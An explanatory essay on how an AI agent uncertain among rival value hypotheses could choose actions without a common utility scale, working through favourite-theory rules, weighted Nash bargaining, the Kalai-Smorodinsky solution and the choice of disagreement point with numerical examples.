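# Bargaining and voting rules for acting on rival value hypotheses without a common utility scale

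## Why look for a rule that needs no common utility scale?

An AI agent may have to act while uncertain what it should value. Its designers can represent this uncertainty much like uncertainty about facts, by listing several value hypotheses, or candidate accounts of value, and assigning each a probability, which is the agent's credence in it. Some value hypotheses are utility functions, which assign a number to every option, while others only rank the options from best to worst. When the hypotheses recommend different actions, the agent needs a rule for choosing one action based on the hypotheses and its credences in them.

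Philosophers study the same problem for human beings as moral uncertainty, with moral theories in place of value hypotheses. Catholic theologians argued over it from the sixteenth century on, and *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) is a book-length modern treatment. AI researchers have since borrowed the framework. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) applies it to an imaginary firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The robot can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin on which many diabetics may depend. A rule that sends the robot wherever someone is in immediate danger favours the patient, while a utilitarian calculation may favour the insulin. Szabo and Modgil write each theory as a function from actions to numbers and give it a credence, which in their setting is the share of people who endorse the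 theory. They set aside where the exact numbers come from.

The most obvious way to combine the hypotheses requires a common utility scale. It multiplies each hypothesis's utility for an option by the credence in that hypothesis, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. This is expected utility over hypotheses, which the philosophical literature calls maximising expected choiceworthiness. MacAskill and colleagues defend it for cases where the utilities are comparable, largely by analogy with uncertainty about facts. Someone who wonders whether it is wrong to eat chicken may not know whether the doubt is about what chickens can experience, a factual matter, or about what makes a creature a person, a moral one. MacAskill and colleagues argue that it would be bizarre if the right decision depended on which it was.

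### What a utility function leaves open

The problem is what utility numbers mean. In decision theory, a lottery is an option that yields various outcomes with given probabilities. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions, some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The conditions are that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences are not circular, that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the agent prefers.

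The theorem allows many utility functions for the same preferences, because multiplying a function by a positive number or adding a constant to it changes none of the preferences it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. The second set of numbers is four times the first plus one, and both represent the same preferences.

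This freedom is harmless for one traveller but not for two. Suppose that both have these preferences, but the first would love Cardiff and the second merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. Their choices among destinations and lotteries don't reveal this difference, so we cannot work out from those choices alone how to convert one traveller's units of utility into the other's. The same problem arises with value hypotheses. To add their utilities, the agent needs a common scale, meaning a rate for converting one hypothesis's units into another's, and it has to get that rate from something other than the preferences.

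### The three-option example

A small case shows how much depends on the rate. The agent must choose between three options, A, B and C, which make up the menu (the set of options in one decision). It has credence 0.6 in hypothesis 1 and 0.4 in hypothesis 2. The utilities follow a pattern from *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019), multiplied by ten.

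| Option | Hypothesis 1 (credence 0.6) | Hypothesis 2 (credence 0.4) | Weighted sum | Weighted sum with hypothesis 2 multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4 | 400 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 284.2 |

With the original numbers, C wins with 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 7 = 7. If we multiply every utility under hypothesis 2 by 100, A, B and C get 0, 1000 and 700. Hypothesis 2 still ranks B above C and C above A, and still ranks C equal to a lottery with a 70% chance of B and a 30% chance of A, so it is the same hypothesis in different units. But B now wins, with 400 against about 284 for C.

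If the multiplier on hypothesis 2 is k, the totals are 6 for A, 4k for B and 4.2 + 2.8k for C. A wins when k is below about 0.64, C wins between there and 3.5, and B wins above 3.5, so each option is the right answer for some choice of units. Adding a constant does not change the ranking, since it raises all three totals by the same amount. The multiplier in effect overrides the credences. At k = 100, the two hypotheses carry weights of 0.6 and 40, as if the agent were 98.5% confident in hypothesis 2.

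*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* surveys several ways philosophers have proposed to find the missing exchange rate. One is to look for a pair of outcomes on which two theories seem to agree, and treat the difference between those outcomes as equally large under both. Another is range normalisation, which rescales each hypothesis so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. A third is to hold that there are absolute amounts of value, as there are absolute amounts of electric charge, whatever units people use to measure them. The survey finds significant objections to each but is hopeful overall. That hope seems weaker for some pairs of hypotheses. If one theory gives value only to happiness and another only to virtue, neither contains any exchange rate between the two. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, gives the example of total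 and average utilitarianism, which value the sum and the mean of well-being. At the natural-seeming rate of one to one, average utilitarianism would count for almost nothing in most decisions, because in a world of eight billion people a one-unit benefit to one person raises the total by 1 and the average by one eight-billionth. Any other rate seems arbitrary.

An agent that must act before anyone settles this has a reason to look for rules with the property of scale invariance: multiplying one hypothesis's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, never changes the choice. (A common scale would not end all doubts about summing either, because a mixture of wrong utility functions is itself a wrong utility function.)

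An agent without a common scale can still rule out some options. A coin toss between A and B is worth 5 under each hypothesis and C is worth 7 under each, so C is better than the coin toss whichever hypothesis is true. An option is Pareto-dominated when another option is better under at least one hypothesis and at least as good under all the rest. This test compares numbers only within a hypothesis, so no change of units can affect it. It does not settle much, though, because none of A, B and C dominates another and the agent still has to choose among them.

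### Three kinds of information

The rules the agent can use depend on what its hypotheses contain. MacAskill and colleagues base their whole approach on this, and three of the cases they distinguish matter here.

The least informative hypotheses are ordinal, meaning they rank the options but don't specify how much better one is than another. Any numbering that preserves the order represents such a hypothesis equally well, so averages of the numbers are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two even lotteries, one over outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other over outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Relabelling the 5 as 10 preserves the order but puts the second ahead, 5 to 3. Voting rules can work with ordinal hypotheses. Borda scoring, for example, gives an option points based on how many others are below and above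 it in each ranking.

In the middle case, each hypothesis supplies a utility function, but the functions share no common scale. The agent may then use facts such as "C lies seven tenths of the way from the worst option to the best", which remain true under any change of units. Nash bargaining uses facts of this kind. It measures an option's gain over some fallback outcome under each hypothesis, then multiplies the gains instead of adding them. The agent can also use voting rules, but these ignore everything in the utilities except the order of the options.

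The agent can compute expected utility without further conventions only if all the hypotheses assign utilities on a common scale. A single ordinal hypothesis with positive credence makes this calculation impossible, because a ranking has no numbers to average.

How often an agent will be in the poorest case, with only rankings to work from, is open to dispute. Economists long treated this case as normal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Kenneth Arrow, whose theorem sets limits on rules that use only rankings, held that comparing different people's utilities "has no meaning". Amartya Sen answered that a planner who ranks social outcomes may need richer information than orderings. Purely ordinal moral theories are open to a more direct doubt. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes three options: giving $5,000 to a malaria charity,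 giving $4,999 to it, and bombing a school. A purely ordinal theory can rank them in that order but cannot express that the second is a little worse than the first and the third a great deal worse, so it is hard to see why anyone would find it credible. This suggests that many hypotheses that look ordinal are really utility functions with some of the numbers vague, and that a rule that uses only rankings will often discard information they contain.

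### Two simple rules that avoid the scale

The simplest rule that needs no common utility scale is to act on the hypothesis with the highest credence and ignore the others. Philosophers call this My Favourite Theory. A similar rule, My Favourite Option, totals the credences of the hypotheses under which each option is best (or at least permissible) and picks the option with the highest total. The prompt in *MET* (2026), a method for moral reasoning by language models in several languages, includes rules close to both of these, along with maximising expected value, as possible grounds for the model's judgment.

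*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives an example in which the favourite-theory and favourite-option rules pick different meals. Kira has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% that the welfare of all animals does, and 20% in a flat ban on eating pork. She can order pork pie, linguine with clams, or lentil curry. The favourite-theory rule picks the pie, which is best under her most probable view. The favourite-option rule picks the linguine, which is acceptable under views with 50% of her credence, against 40% for the pie and 30% for the curry. Newberry and Ord suspect that a weighted sum would favour the curry, since the choice of meal seems to matter far more under the animal-welfare views and the pork ban than under the human-centred view.

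Changing units doesn't affect the favourite-theory rule, but splitting a hypothesis can change the rule's choice. In the three-option example, the rule picks A because hypothesis 1 has credence 0.6. Suppose the agent now notices that hypothesis 1 covers two slightly different versions, each with credence 0.3, which agree completely about A, B and C. Hypothesis 2, still at 0.4, becomes the favourite, and the rule switches to B even though the agent has learned nothing that bears on the decision. An agent that learns its hypotheses from data could easily hold hundreds of variants that differ in one parameter, and the favourite would then depend on how finely somebody chose to divide them.

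Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed counting two theories as one if and only if the agent is certain never to face a situation in which their prescriptions differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply with an agent that has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse off count for more. The versions differ in how much more, which matters only in rare cases. The proposal still counts them separately, so utilitarianism is the favourite, and the agent must follow it even where all 98 versions of prioritarianism recommend a different option. Gustafsson answers that this objection assumes either the favourite-option rule or that the 98 versions belong together, and that in the latter case there must be some non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, which the favourite-theory rule could adopt. That may be so, but nobody has stated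 such a grouping principle, so people building an agent cannot use it.

This kind of splitting does not change the favourite-option rule's choice, since 0.3 and 0.3 still add up to 0.6 for A. However, adding a near-copy of an option can change it. Suppose the menu also contains A′, a trivial variant of A, and one version of hypothesis 1 ranks A slightly higher while the other ranks A′ slightly higher. Then A and A′ have 0.3 each, and B wins with 0.4.

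Most critics reject both rules for ignoring how much is at stake. In Gustafsson's statement of the usual complaint, one option is worth 5 under the first theory and 1 under the second, the other is worth 4 under both, and the agent has slightly more credence in the first theory. Both rules choose the first option, which gains one unit if the first theory is true and loses three if the second is. Gustafsson points out that the complaint assumes what is in question, because three units under one theory can outweigh one unit under the other only if there is an exchange rate between them. Someone who denies that there is such a rate need not accept the complaint.

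That reply answers this form of the complaint, but another form needs no exchange rate. MacAskill and colleagues describe a doctor, Susan, who can give a drug to a human patient, give it to a chimpanzee, or split it between them. She is evenly divided on whether the chimpanzee's welfare matters. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong under both views, while each of the other two options is right under one view and extremely wrong under the other. Splitting seems sensible, but neither simple rule can choose it, because it is not the best option under either view. C is in the same position in the three-option example. If its utility rises from 7 to 9.9 under both hypotheses, the two rules still pick A. They ignore that C is nearly as good as the best option under each hypothesis, which can be established without comparing utilities between hypotheses. This does not prove that C is right, since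 a weighted sum would still favour A if the multiplier on hypothesis 2 were small enough, but a rule that can never respond to it discards information the agent has.

The more elaborate scale-free rules are meant to use more of that information or to share influence more evenly. Bargaining rules favour options that bring a good gain under every hypothesis. Voting rules such as Borda scoring count whole rankings, whereas the favourite-option rule counts only first places. A random dictator rule picks one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to the credence in it, and takes that hypothesis's favourite option. Resource shares divide a budget among the hypotheses in proportion to credence and spend each part as its hypothesis recommends. Newberry and Ord propose an internal parliament in which imaginary delegates, assigned to hypotheses in proportion to credence, negotiate and then vote.

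Three tests help distinguish these rules. The first is what each rule chooses, in the three-option example and in harder cases, and whether it ever selects a Pareto-dominated option. The second is consistency across many decisions, as the agent's menus and credences change. Gustafsson shows that several rules that avoid a common scale, including Borda scoring, can commit the agent to a plan with lower expected value under every hypothesis than another plan it could have followed. The third is manipulation, since whoever writes the menu, divides up the hypotheses or reports the utilities may be able to steer the result.

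## How does Nash bargaining choose between value hypotheses?

Bargaining theory studies what two parties should settle on when several agreements would benefit both of them. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gave the subject its standard form, with a rule that needs no common utility scale between the parties. In one of its examples, Bill and Jack have no money and can only barter. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each assigns a utility to every item, and many swaps would leave both better off. Under Nash's rule, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. This raises Bill's utility by 12 and Jack's by 5. The rule selects this swap because the product of the gains, 60, is the highest that any swap or lottery over swaps can achieve.

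Maximising the sum of the gains would favour a different swap, in which Bill keeps the ball because it is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack. But we could triple all of Jack's numbers without changing his preferences, and then the sum would be larger if Jack had the ball. The product avoids this problem because tripling Jack's numbers triples it for every swap.

An agent can do the same calculation with value hypotheses in place of people, working out which option has the largest product. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that a bargaining rule can be read as a prediction of what rational negotiators will agree to, which was Nash's own reading, or as a recommendation of the kind an arbitrator makes. Only the second reading carries over to value hypotheses, because no negotiation takes place. Nash's assumptions therefore need a defence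 as good ways of choosing, even if they describe how sensible people bargain.

### The four axioms

Nash's problem starts from a set of attainable utilities. With two hypotheses, we can plot each option as a point, with its utility under hypothesis 1 on one axis and its utility under hypothesis 2 on the other. A lottery between two options lies on the line segment joining them. So if the agent can use lotteries, the set is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

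The problem also includes a disagreement point, the outcome from which the rule measures gains. When people bargain, this is what happens if they fail to agree. The right disagreement point is much less clear for an agent with several hypotheses, and the choice can change the result. This section uses the worst available utility under each hypothesis, which is (0, 0) in the three-option example.

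Nash then asked what a reasonable solution would have to look like, and imposed four conditions:

- No attainable point is better than the solution under both hypotheses.
- Changing the units or the zero point of either utility function does not change which option wins. (Nash built this scale invariance into his set-up and did not list it separately.)
- If the picture looks the same after the two hypotheses trade places, the solution gives both the same gain.
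- If some options disappear from the menu but the winning option and the disagreement point stay, the same option still wins.

The last condition is usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but social choice theory uses that name for something else. Thomson (2022), in *On the Axiomatic Theory of Bargaining*, calls it contraction independence, to avoid prejudging whether the missing options were irrelevant. It is also the most disputed of the four conditions. Thomson mentions that Nash later had misgivings about it, and that critics thought some contractions were biased and that removing only options that favour one party might be a reason to adjust the outcome.

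### Why only the product satisfies them

Nash showed that exactly one rule meets all four conditions. To prove this, we start with any convex set of attainable utilities, with the disagreement point at zero, and find the point where the product of the two gains is largest. Scale invariance lets us choose units in which this point is (1, 1), so the largest product is 1.

In these units, no attainable point has gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, every point on the line segment from (1, 1) to it would also be attainable, because the set is convex. A small enough step along that segment would change the gains by amounts whose sum is positive, raising their product above 1. This contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the point with the largest product.

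The whole set therefore lies on one side of the line where the gains add up to 2. Nash draws a square on that side, with one edge along the line, that is symmetric between the two hypotheses and large enough to contain the set. If the square were the set of attainable utilities, the solution would have to give equal gains, by symmetry, and no other point could be better under both hypotheses. Only (1, 1) meets both requirements. The original set lies inside the square and also contains (1, 1), so by contraction independence (1, 1) is its solution too. Any rule that meets the four conditions must therefore pick the point with the largest product.

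### Credences as exponents

Nash's symmetry condition treats the two parties as equals, but an agent may have more credence in one hypothesis than in another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, who in 2019 knew of no earlier attempt to apply bargaining theory to moral uncertainty, therefore use a weighted version. If g1 and g2 are an option's gains under the two hypotheses and p1 and p2 are the credences, the agent picks the option or lottery with the largest value of

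g1^p1 × g2^p2

with one more factor for each further hypothesis. Scale invariance takes one line to check. Multiplying hypothesis 2's utilities by k turns g2^p2 into k^p2 × g2^p2, so every option's score rises by the same factor. Adding a constant has no effect at all, since it shifts the option and the disagreement point equally and leaves the gain as it was.

Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, gives one reason to use credences as exponents. He showed that the weighted rules are exactly the ones that satisfy Nash's conditions other than symmetry, and also exactly the ones that come from applying the symmetric rule to copies of the players. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 correspond to three copies of hypothesis 1 and two of hypothesis 2, all with equal standing. The product of their gains is g1³ × g2², and its fifth root is g1^0.6 × g2^0.4. *Weighted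 randomized dictatorship and the asymmetric Nash solution* (2016) derives the same formula from axioms centered on a weighted random dictatorship.

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd still calls the weighted version undermotivated. The two derivations answer part of this complaint by showing that the exponents are a non-arbitrary way to give some players more weight than others. But they don't show that a hypothesis's probability should work like bargaining power, so a defender of the rule has to argue for that separately.

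Using credences as exponents avoids the favourite-theory rule's sensitivity to how hypotheses are divided. If the agent splits hypothesis 1 into two identical versions with credence 0.3 each, their factors multiply to g1^0.3 × g1^0.3 = g1^0.6, as before. Splitting it into near-copies changes the result only slightly. If an option's gain is 7 under one version and 7.2 under the other, the pair acts like a single hypothesis with credence 0.6 and a gain of about 7.1. An agent with hundreds of slightly different variants would get roughly the same answer however finely its designers had divided them, provided that none of the gains is close to zero.

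This protection depends on the copies dividing the original credence between them. In Nash's unweighted rule every player has the same exponent, so adding a copy adds influence. According to a review of *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986), Kalai noticed that a person can often get more under that rule by dividing their interests between two formally independent agents.

### What the logarithm does to small gains

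Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing which option comes first. The agent maximises

p1 × log(g1) + p2 × log(g2)

so it is computing an expected value over hypotheses after all, but with the logarithm of each gain in place of the utility. The arbitrary multiplier k becomes an added constant, p2 × log(k), which is the same for every option and drops out of the comparison.

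Doubling a gain always raises its logarithm by the same amount, so raising a gain from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as raising it from 5 to 10 under the same hypothesis. Going from 1 to 2 counts about five times as much as going from 7 to 8. The rule therefore mostly favors improvements under hypotheses where the gains are small. At a gain of zero, the logarithm is minus infinity and the product is zero, so an option with no gain under some hypothesis loses to any option with at least a small gain under all of them, even if the agent has very little credence in that hypothesis.

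The Nash rule averages over uncertainty about facts before it takes the logarithm. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with two equally likely hypotheses and two equally likely states of the world. The first option is worth 2 under hypothesis 1 and 1 under hypothesis 2 in one state, and the reverse in the other. The second option is worth 2 under hypothesis 1 and 1 under hypothesis 2 in both states. If these numbers are on a common scale, both options have an expected utility of 1.5 across the hypotheses. The Nash rule ranks the first option higher, with a score of 0.58 against 0.5 in base-2 logarithms, because that option averages 1.5 under each hypothesis. So the rule is averse to risk about which hypothesis is true, but adds no aversion to risk about facts beyond what the hypotheses themselves contain.

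### The three-option example

The credences are again 0.6 and 0.4. The disagreement point is (0, 0), so each option's utilities equal its gains. The table includes the best lottery between A and B, which gives A a 60% chance.

| Option | Gains | Nash product | Nash product with hypothesis 2 multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 and 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% A, 40% B | 6 and 4 | 5.1 | 32.2 |
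| C | 7 and 7 | 7 | 44.2 |

Multiplying hypothesis 2's utilities by 100 made B the winner under the weighted sum. Under Nash bargaining, the same change multiplies every option's score by 100^0.4, or about 6.3, so C still wins.

No lottery beats C either. A weighted product of this kind is never larger than the weighted sum with the same weights, so a lottery with expected gains x and y scores at most 0.6x + 0.4y. This sum is 6 for A, 4 for B and 7 for C. A lottery's sum is an average of those three numbers, so it can't exceed 7, and it reaches 7 only if the lottery gives C for certain.

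Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the same case with utilities rescaled to (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). They find that the middle option beats every other option and lottery as long as the credence in hypothesis 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7. This compromise offers 70% of the best possible gain under both hypotheses, so it wins outright until one of the credences exceeds 70%. Above that, the rule chooses a lottery between the compromise and the more probable hypothesis's favourite. In the three-option example, a credence of 0.8 in hypothesis 1 gives a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of C, while a credence of 0.9 gives a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C.

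An agent that cannot use lotteries, or whose designers don't want it to, chooses C at any credence short of certainty, because A and B both have a product of zero. With 99% credence in hypothesis 1, the agent would give up 3 of the 10 units available under that hypothesis because of a 1% chance that hypothesis 2 is true. Without lotteries, Nash's convexity assumption fails, and credences short of certainty have no influence on this choice.

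### Two opposed options

Without C, the agent has only A and B, and each hypothesis favours a different one. If the agent picks A with probability q, the gain is q times its maximum under hypothesis 1 and (1 − q) times its maximum under hypothesis 2. The product is a constant times q^p1 × (1 − q)^p2, which is largest when q equals p1. The agent therefore picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4.

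This is the same lottery that the random dictator rule uses. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the two rules always coincide when there are two opposed options and gains are measured from each hypothesis's worst option. The size of the stakes affects only the constant, so the lottery is the same whether hypothesis 1 counts the choice as trivial or momentous. With only two options, the decision contains no other difference in value to compare this one with. An agent with 99% credence in hypothesis 1 still picks B with 1% probability.

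With more options, the random dictator lottery provides a floor. The line from Nash's proof, adapted to the credences, shows that the gain under each hypothesis is never less than its credence times the largest gain it could have had. Hypothesis 1 is sure of at least 60% of its maximum and hypothesis 2 of at least 40%. Choosing C gives 70% under both. (The floor holds for any menu when the gains start from the worst option, and for any number of hypotheses.)

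The two-option result also applies to dividing a budget. Lloyd describes a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60% credence that global health charities are by far the best cause, and 40% that it is far better to help future generations by fighting climate change. If the value of each cause is proportional to the money it receives, the Nash rule splits the budget 60 to 40.

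Lloyd points out that the split often stops matching the credences when value is not proportional to money. Suppose that under the health hypothesis, value rises with the square root of the donation. The square root halves that hypothesis's exponent from 0.6 to 0.3, while the other exponent stays at 0.4, so health charities get three sevenths of the money, about 43%. The same thing happens between people in an example by Kıbrıs, where the European Union and a country that wants to join negotiate over a tariff, which the country wants high. They settle on a rate of 1/2 if the country's utility rises linearly with the rate and the Union's falls linearly, but only 1/3 if the country's utility rises with the square root of the rate instead. A party generally does better under Nash's rule when its opponent is more averse to risk.

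Nash bargaining divides gains in utility, and money only as a means to them, so a more probable hypothesis can get less than half the money when its returns diminish. The health hypothesis gets 43% of the budget, which produces 65% of the value that the whole budget would have produced under that hypothesis, so the floor of 60% still holds.

For the same reason, the rule does not distinguish between dividing money and gambling with it. With proportional values, giving 60% of the budget to health charities has the same product as giving them the whole budget with probability 0.6. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the rule, because they doubt that people who want to split a donation would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for all of it. Lloyd is less sure that the result is implausible, since someone who prefers the split may have hypotheses with diminishing returns, in which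 case the rule also ranks the split higher.

### The Kalai-Smorodinsky alternative

Contraction independence was the most disputed of Nash's conditions. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced it with individual monotonicity, which requires that a party not end up worse off when the menu grows and the other party's best available gain stays the same. They showed that the resulting four axioms lead to a different solution.

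Their solution expresses the gain under each hypothesis as a share of the largest gain available under that hypothesis, counting only options that don't fall below the disagreement point for another hypothesis. It then selects the highest attainable point at which the shares are equal. On the graph, a line runs from the disagreement point towards the point where every hypothesis would have its maximum, and the solution is where that line reaches the edge of the attainable set. Shares have no units, so the solution is scale-invariant. In the three-option example, both maxima are 10, so the line runs from (0, 0) towards (10, 10) and reaches the edge at (7, 7), which is C.

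The two rules can choose different options when more options are added to the menu. In the table below, D has utilities of 10 and 6.5 under the two hypotheses, E has 0 and 15, and the disagreement point stays at (0, 0).

| Menu | Nash choice (credences 0.6 and 0.4) | Kalai-Smorodinsky choice |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C, with gains of 7 and 7 | C, with gains of 7 and 7 |
| A, B, C, D | D, with gains of 10 and 6.5 | 74% D and 26% B, with gains of 7.4 and 7.4 |
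| A, B, C, E | C, with gains of 7 and 7 | 81% C and 19% E, with gains of 5.7 and 8.5 |

The Nash rule violates monotonicity when D is added. D improves the menu and leaves the maximum under hypothesis 1 at 10, yet the gain under hypothesis 2 falls from 7 to 6.5. Adding E shows how the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can violate contraction independence. E raises the maximum under hypothesis 2 to 15, so a gain of 7 is now less than half the maximum, and the rule compensates by moving from C to a lottery with gains of 5.7 and 8.5. Suppose E is then removed, but an option with the same gains as that lottery stays on the menu. The maximum under hypothesis 2 falls back to 10 and the rule returns to C, even though the gains it chose before are still available.

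Between two people, someone who loses out because the options improved could reasonably complain, and perhaps so could someone whose best prospects have risen while their share has not. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that the argument from raised prospects has about as much merit for moral theories as for people. The argument from monotonicity seems weaker for value hypotheses. A hypothesis has no expectations to disappoint, and moving from C to D loses half a unit under one hypothesis and gains three under the other, each on a scale with a maximum of 10. After D is added, the lottery that Kalai-Smorodinsky chooses also has a 26% chance of B, the worst option under the more probable hypothesis.

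A more serious difficulty is that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does not depend on credences. It picks C in the original example whether hypothesis 1 has credence 0.6 or 0.99. Weights can be added, since Dubra (2003), in *An Asymmetric Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, derives a family of unequal versions from modified axioms. The simplest way to use credences is to make the shares proportional to them, by maximising the smallest ratio of share to credence. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, this replaces C with a lottery that gives A with probability 26% and C with probability 74%.

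Splitting a hypothesis then changes the answer. If two identical copies at 0.3 each replace hypothesis 1, their shares are always equal, and the calculation compares that share with 0.3 instead of 0.6. The result is a lottery with a 19% chance of B and an 81% chance of C, so splitting the more probable hypothesis has shifted the choice towards the less probable one. The unweighted version avoids this, since a second identical copy doesn't change the smallest share, but only by ignoring probability altogether. These problems are a strong reason to prefer the Nash product for an agent whose credences matter and which has no natural way to count its hypotheses.

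With more than two hypotheses, requiring equal shares can waste a gain. Two opposed hypotheses may limit each other to shares of one half while an available option would raise a third from one half to its maximum without lowering either. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, avoids this by modifying the equal-shares solution to make the smallest share as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. The Nash product needs no such change, because it increases whenever one hypothesis gains and none loses.

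### Which hypotheses can take part

Both rules require each hypothesis to have a utility function that satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, so that the value of a lottery is the average of the values of its outcomes. Otherwise a statement such as "C is worth 70% of the maximum" would have no fixed meaning, and lotteries would not lie on the straight lines that the proofs rely on. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that this requirement is awkward, since it excludes hypotheses with circular preferences and those that judge a gamble by its worst possible outcome. They add that expected utility over hypotheses has the same limitation.

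The requirement also excludes absolute prohibitions, if these mean that even the smallest chance of a forbidden act outweighs any other consideration, because no finite utility can express that. A designer might substitute a very large penalty, say a million units. But if the forbidden act is available and gains are measured from the worst option, two permitted options that differ by one unit have gains of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001. The logarithms of these gains are almost identical, so the hypothesis has almost no effect on the choice between the two options.

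Some of these exclusions may be temporary. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt did not know how to adapt bargaining theory to hypotheses outside expected utility, but economists have worked on adapting it to people whose preferences don't fit expected utility. The collection *Bargaining and the theory of cooperative games* includes an article from *Econometrica* on such preferences.

Hypotheses that only rank the options are a harder case. Kıbrıs reports a 1969 result by Lloyd Shapley that, with two parties and infinitely many alternatives, a rule that uses only the parties' rankings must either let the same party dictate every time or always choose disagreement. Thomson notes that with more than two parties, there is a rule that uses only rankings, treats the parties alike and is never Pareto-dominated. Kıbrıs says that many such rules also exist for finite menus. But an agent that allows lotteries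 has infinitely many alternatives, even if it starts with three options.

Even if every hypothesis meets the expected-utility conditions, an agent who follows the Nash rule may not. Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that neither the Nash nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice can come from maximising a single preference that satisfies those conditions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not count this in itself against the Nash rule, since any real alternative to expected utility over hypotheses has to break at least one of the conditions. In their 2019 working paper, they still tentatively ranked the rule below a version of expected utility that sets the exchange rate between the hypotheses' utilities by equalising their spread. They did so because the Nash rule treats a gamble as no worse than a safe compromise with the same expected utilities, and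 because its choice can depend on whether the agent settles several questions together or one at a time. In the 2024 journal version, they call the comparison an open question.

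## What happens when the hypotheses cannot agree?

Bargaining rules measure gains from a disagreement point, which describes a real outcome when people bargain. If a union and an employer fail to reach a deal, there may be a strike, and both sides can estimate what they would lose. Value hypotheses inside an agent do not negotiate, so they cannot fail to reach a deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the talk of bargaining "only metaphorical" and see no obvious fact about what would happen without an agreement. The designer of an AI agent therefore has to choose the disagreement point.

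The choice of disagreement point can change the result because the rule only considers options that are at least as good as that point under every hypothesis. Raising the point for one hypothesis can therefore rule out options that favour the others. It also shrinks the gains under that hypothesis, and since the Nash product is most sensitive to small gains, this shifts the selected option further in that hypothesis's favour.

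### Candidates for the disagreement point

The calculations so far measured gains from the worst available outcome under each hypothesis. Together, these worst values form a point that often matches no available option. In the three-option example the point is (0, 0), but no option is worth 0 under both hypotheses. A designer can take the worst values from the whole menu or only from options that are not Pareto-dominated. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see a reason to prefer the second method, since a terrible option that the agent would never choose could otherwise shift the point. Both methods give (0, 0) here because none of A, B and C is dominated.

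The random dictator lottery is a more generous fallback, worth 6 under hypothesis 1 and 4 under hypothesis 2. Measured from (6, 4), C gains only 1 under hypothesis 1 but 3 under hypothesis 2, so the rule now favours raising the smaller gain. A lottery that gives A with probability x and C otherwise has gains of 1 + 3x and 3 − 7x. The agent maximises

0.6 × log(1 + 3x) + 0.4 × log(3 − 7x)

and the maximum is at x = 2.6/21, or about 0.12. The Nash choice changes from C to a lottery of about 88% C and 12% A, with expected utilities of 7.4 and 6.1. (This fallback needs a further rule for ties. If two options are equally good favourites under one hypothesis but differ under another, the lottery does not have a definite value.)

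A third candidate is a fixed default, such as doing nothing. This can give one hypothesis a veto. If the default is A, every other option is worse than A under hypothesis 1, so the agent stays with A even if its credence in hypothesis 1 is 1%.

A fixed default can also favour an improbable hypothesis by being terrible under the probable one. Suppose an agent has 99% credence in hypothesis 1 and can choose only A, B or a lottery between them. Under hypothesis 1, A is worth 10, B is worth 0 and doing nothing is worth −1,000. Under hypothesis 2, B is worth 10, while A and doing nothing are worth 0. Measured from doing nothing, the gains from A and B are 1,010 and 1,000 under hypothesis 1, a difference of only 1%, and 0 and 10 under hypothesis 2. The Nash rule therefore picks B for certain, even though the agent is 99% sure of a hypothesis under which B is worse. If gains were measured from (0,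 0) instead, the rule would pick A with probability 0.99. This effect is familiar in bargaining between people, where someone desperate for a deal has a weak position. It seems perverse for value hypotheses, because the agent will avoid the disaster whichever option it picks. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for this effect with two options, but are unsure whether real decisions meet it.

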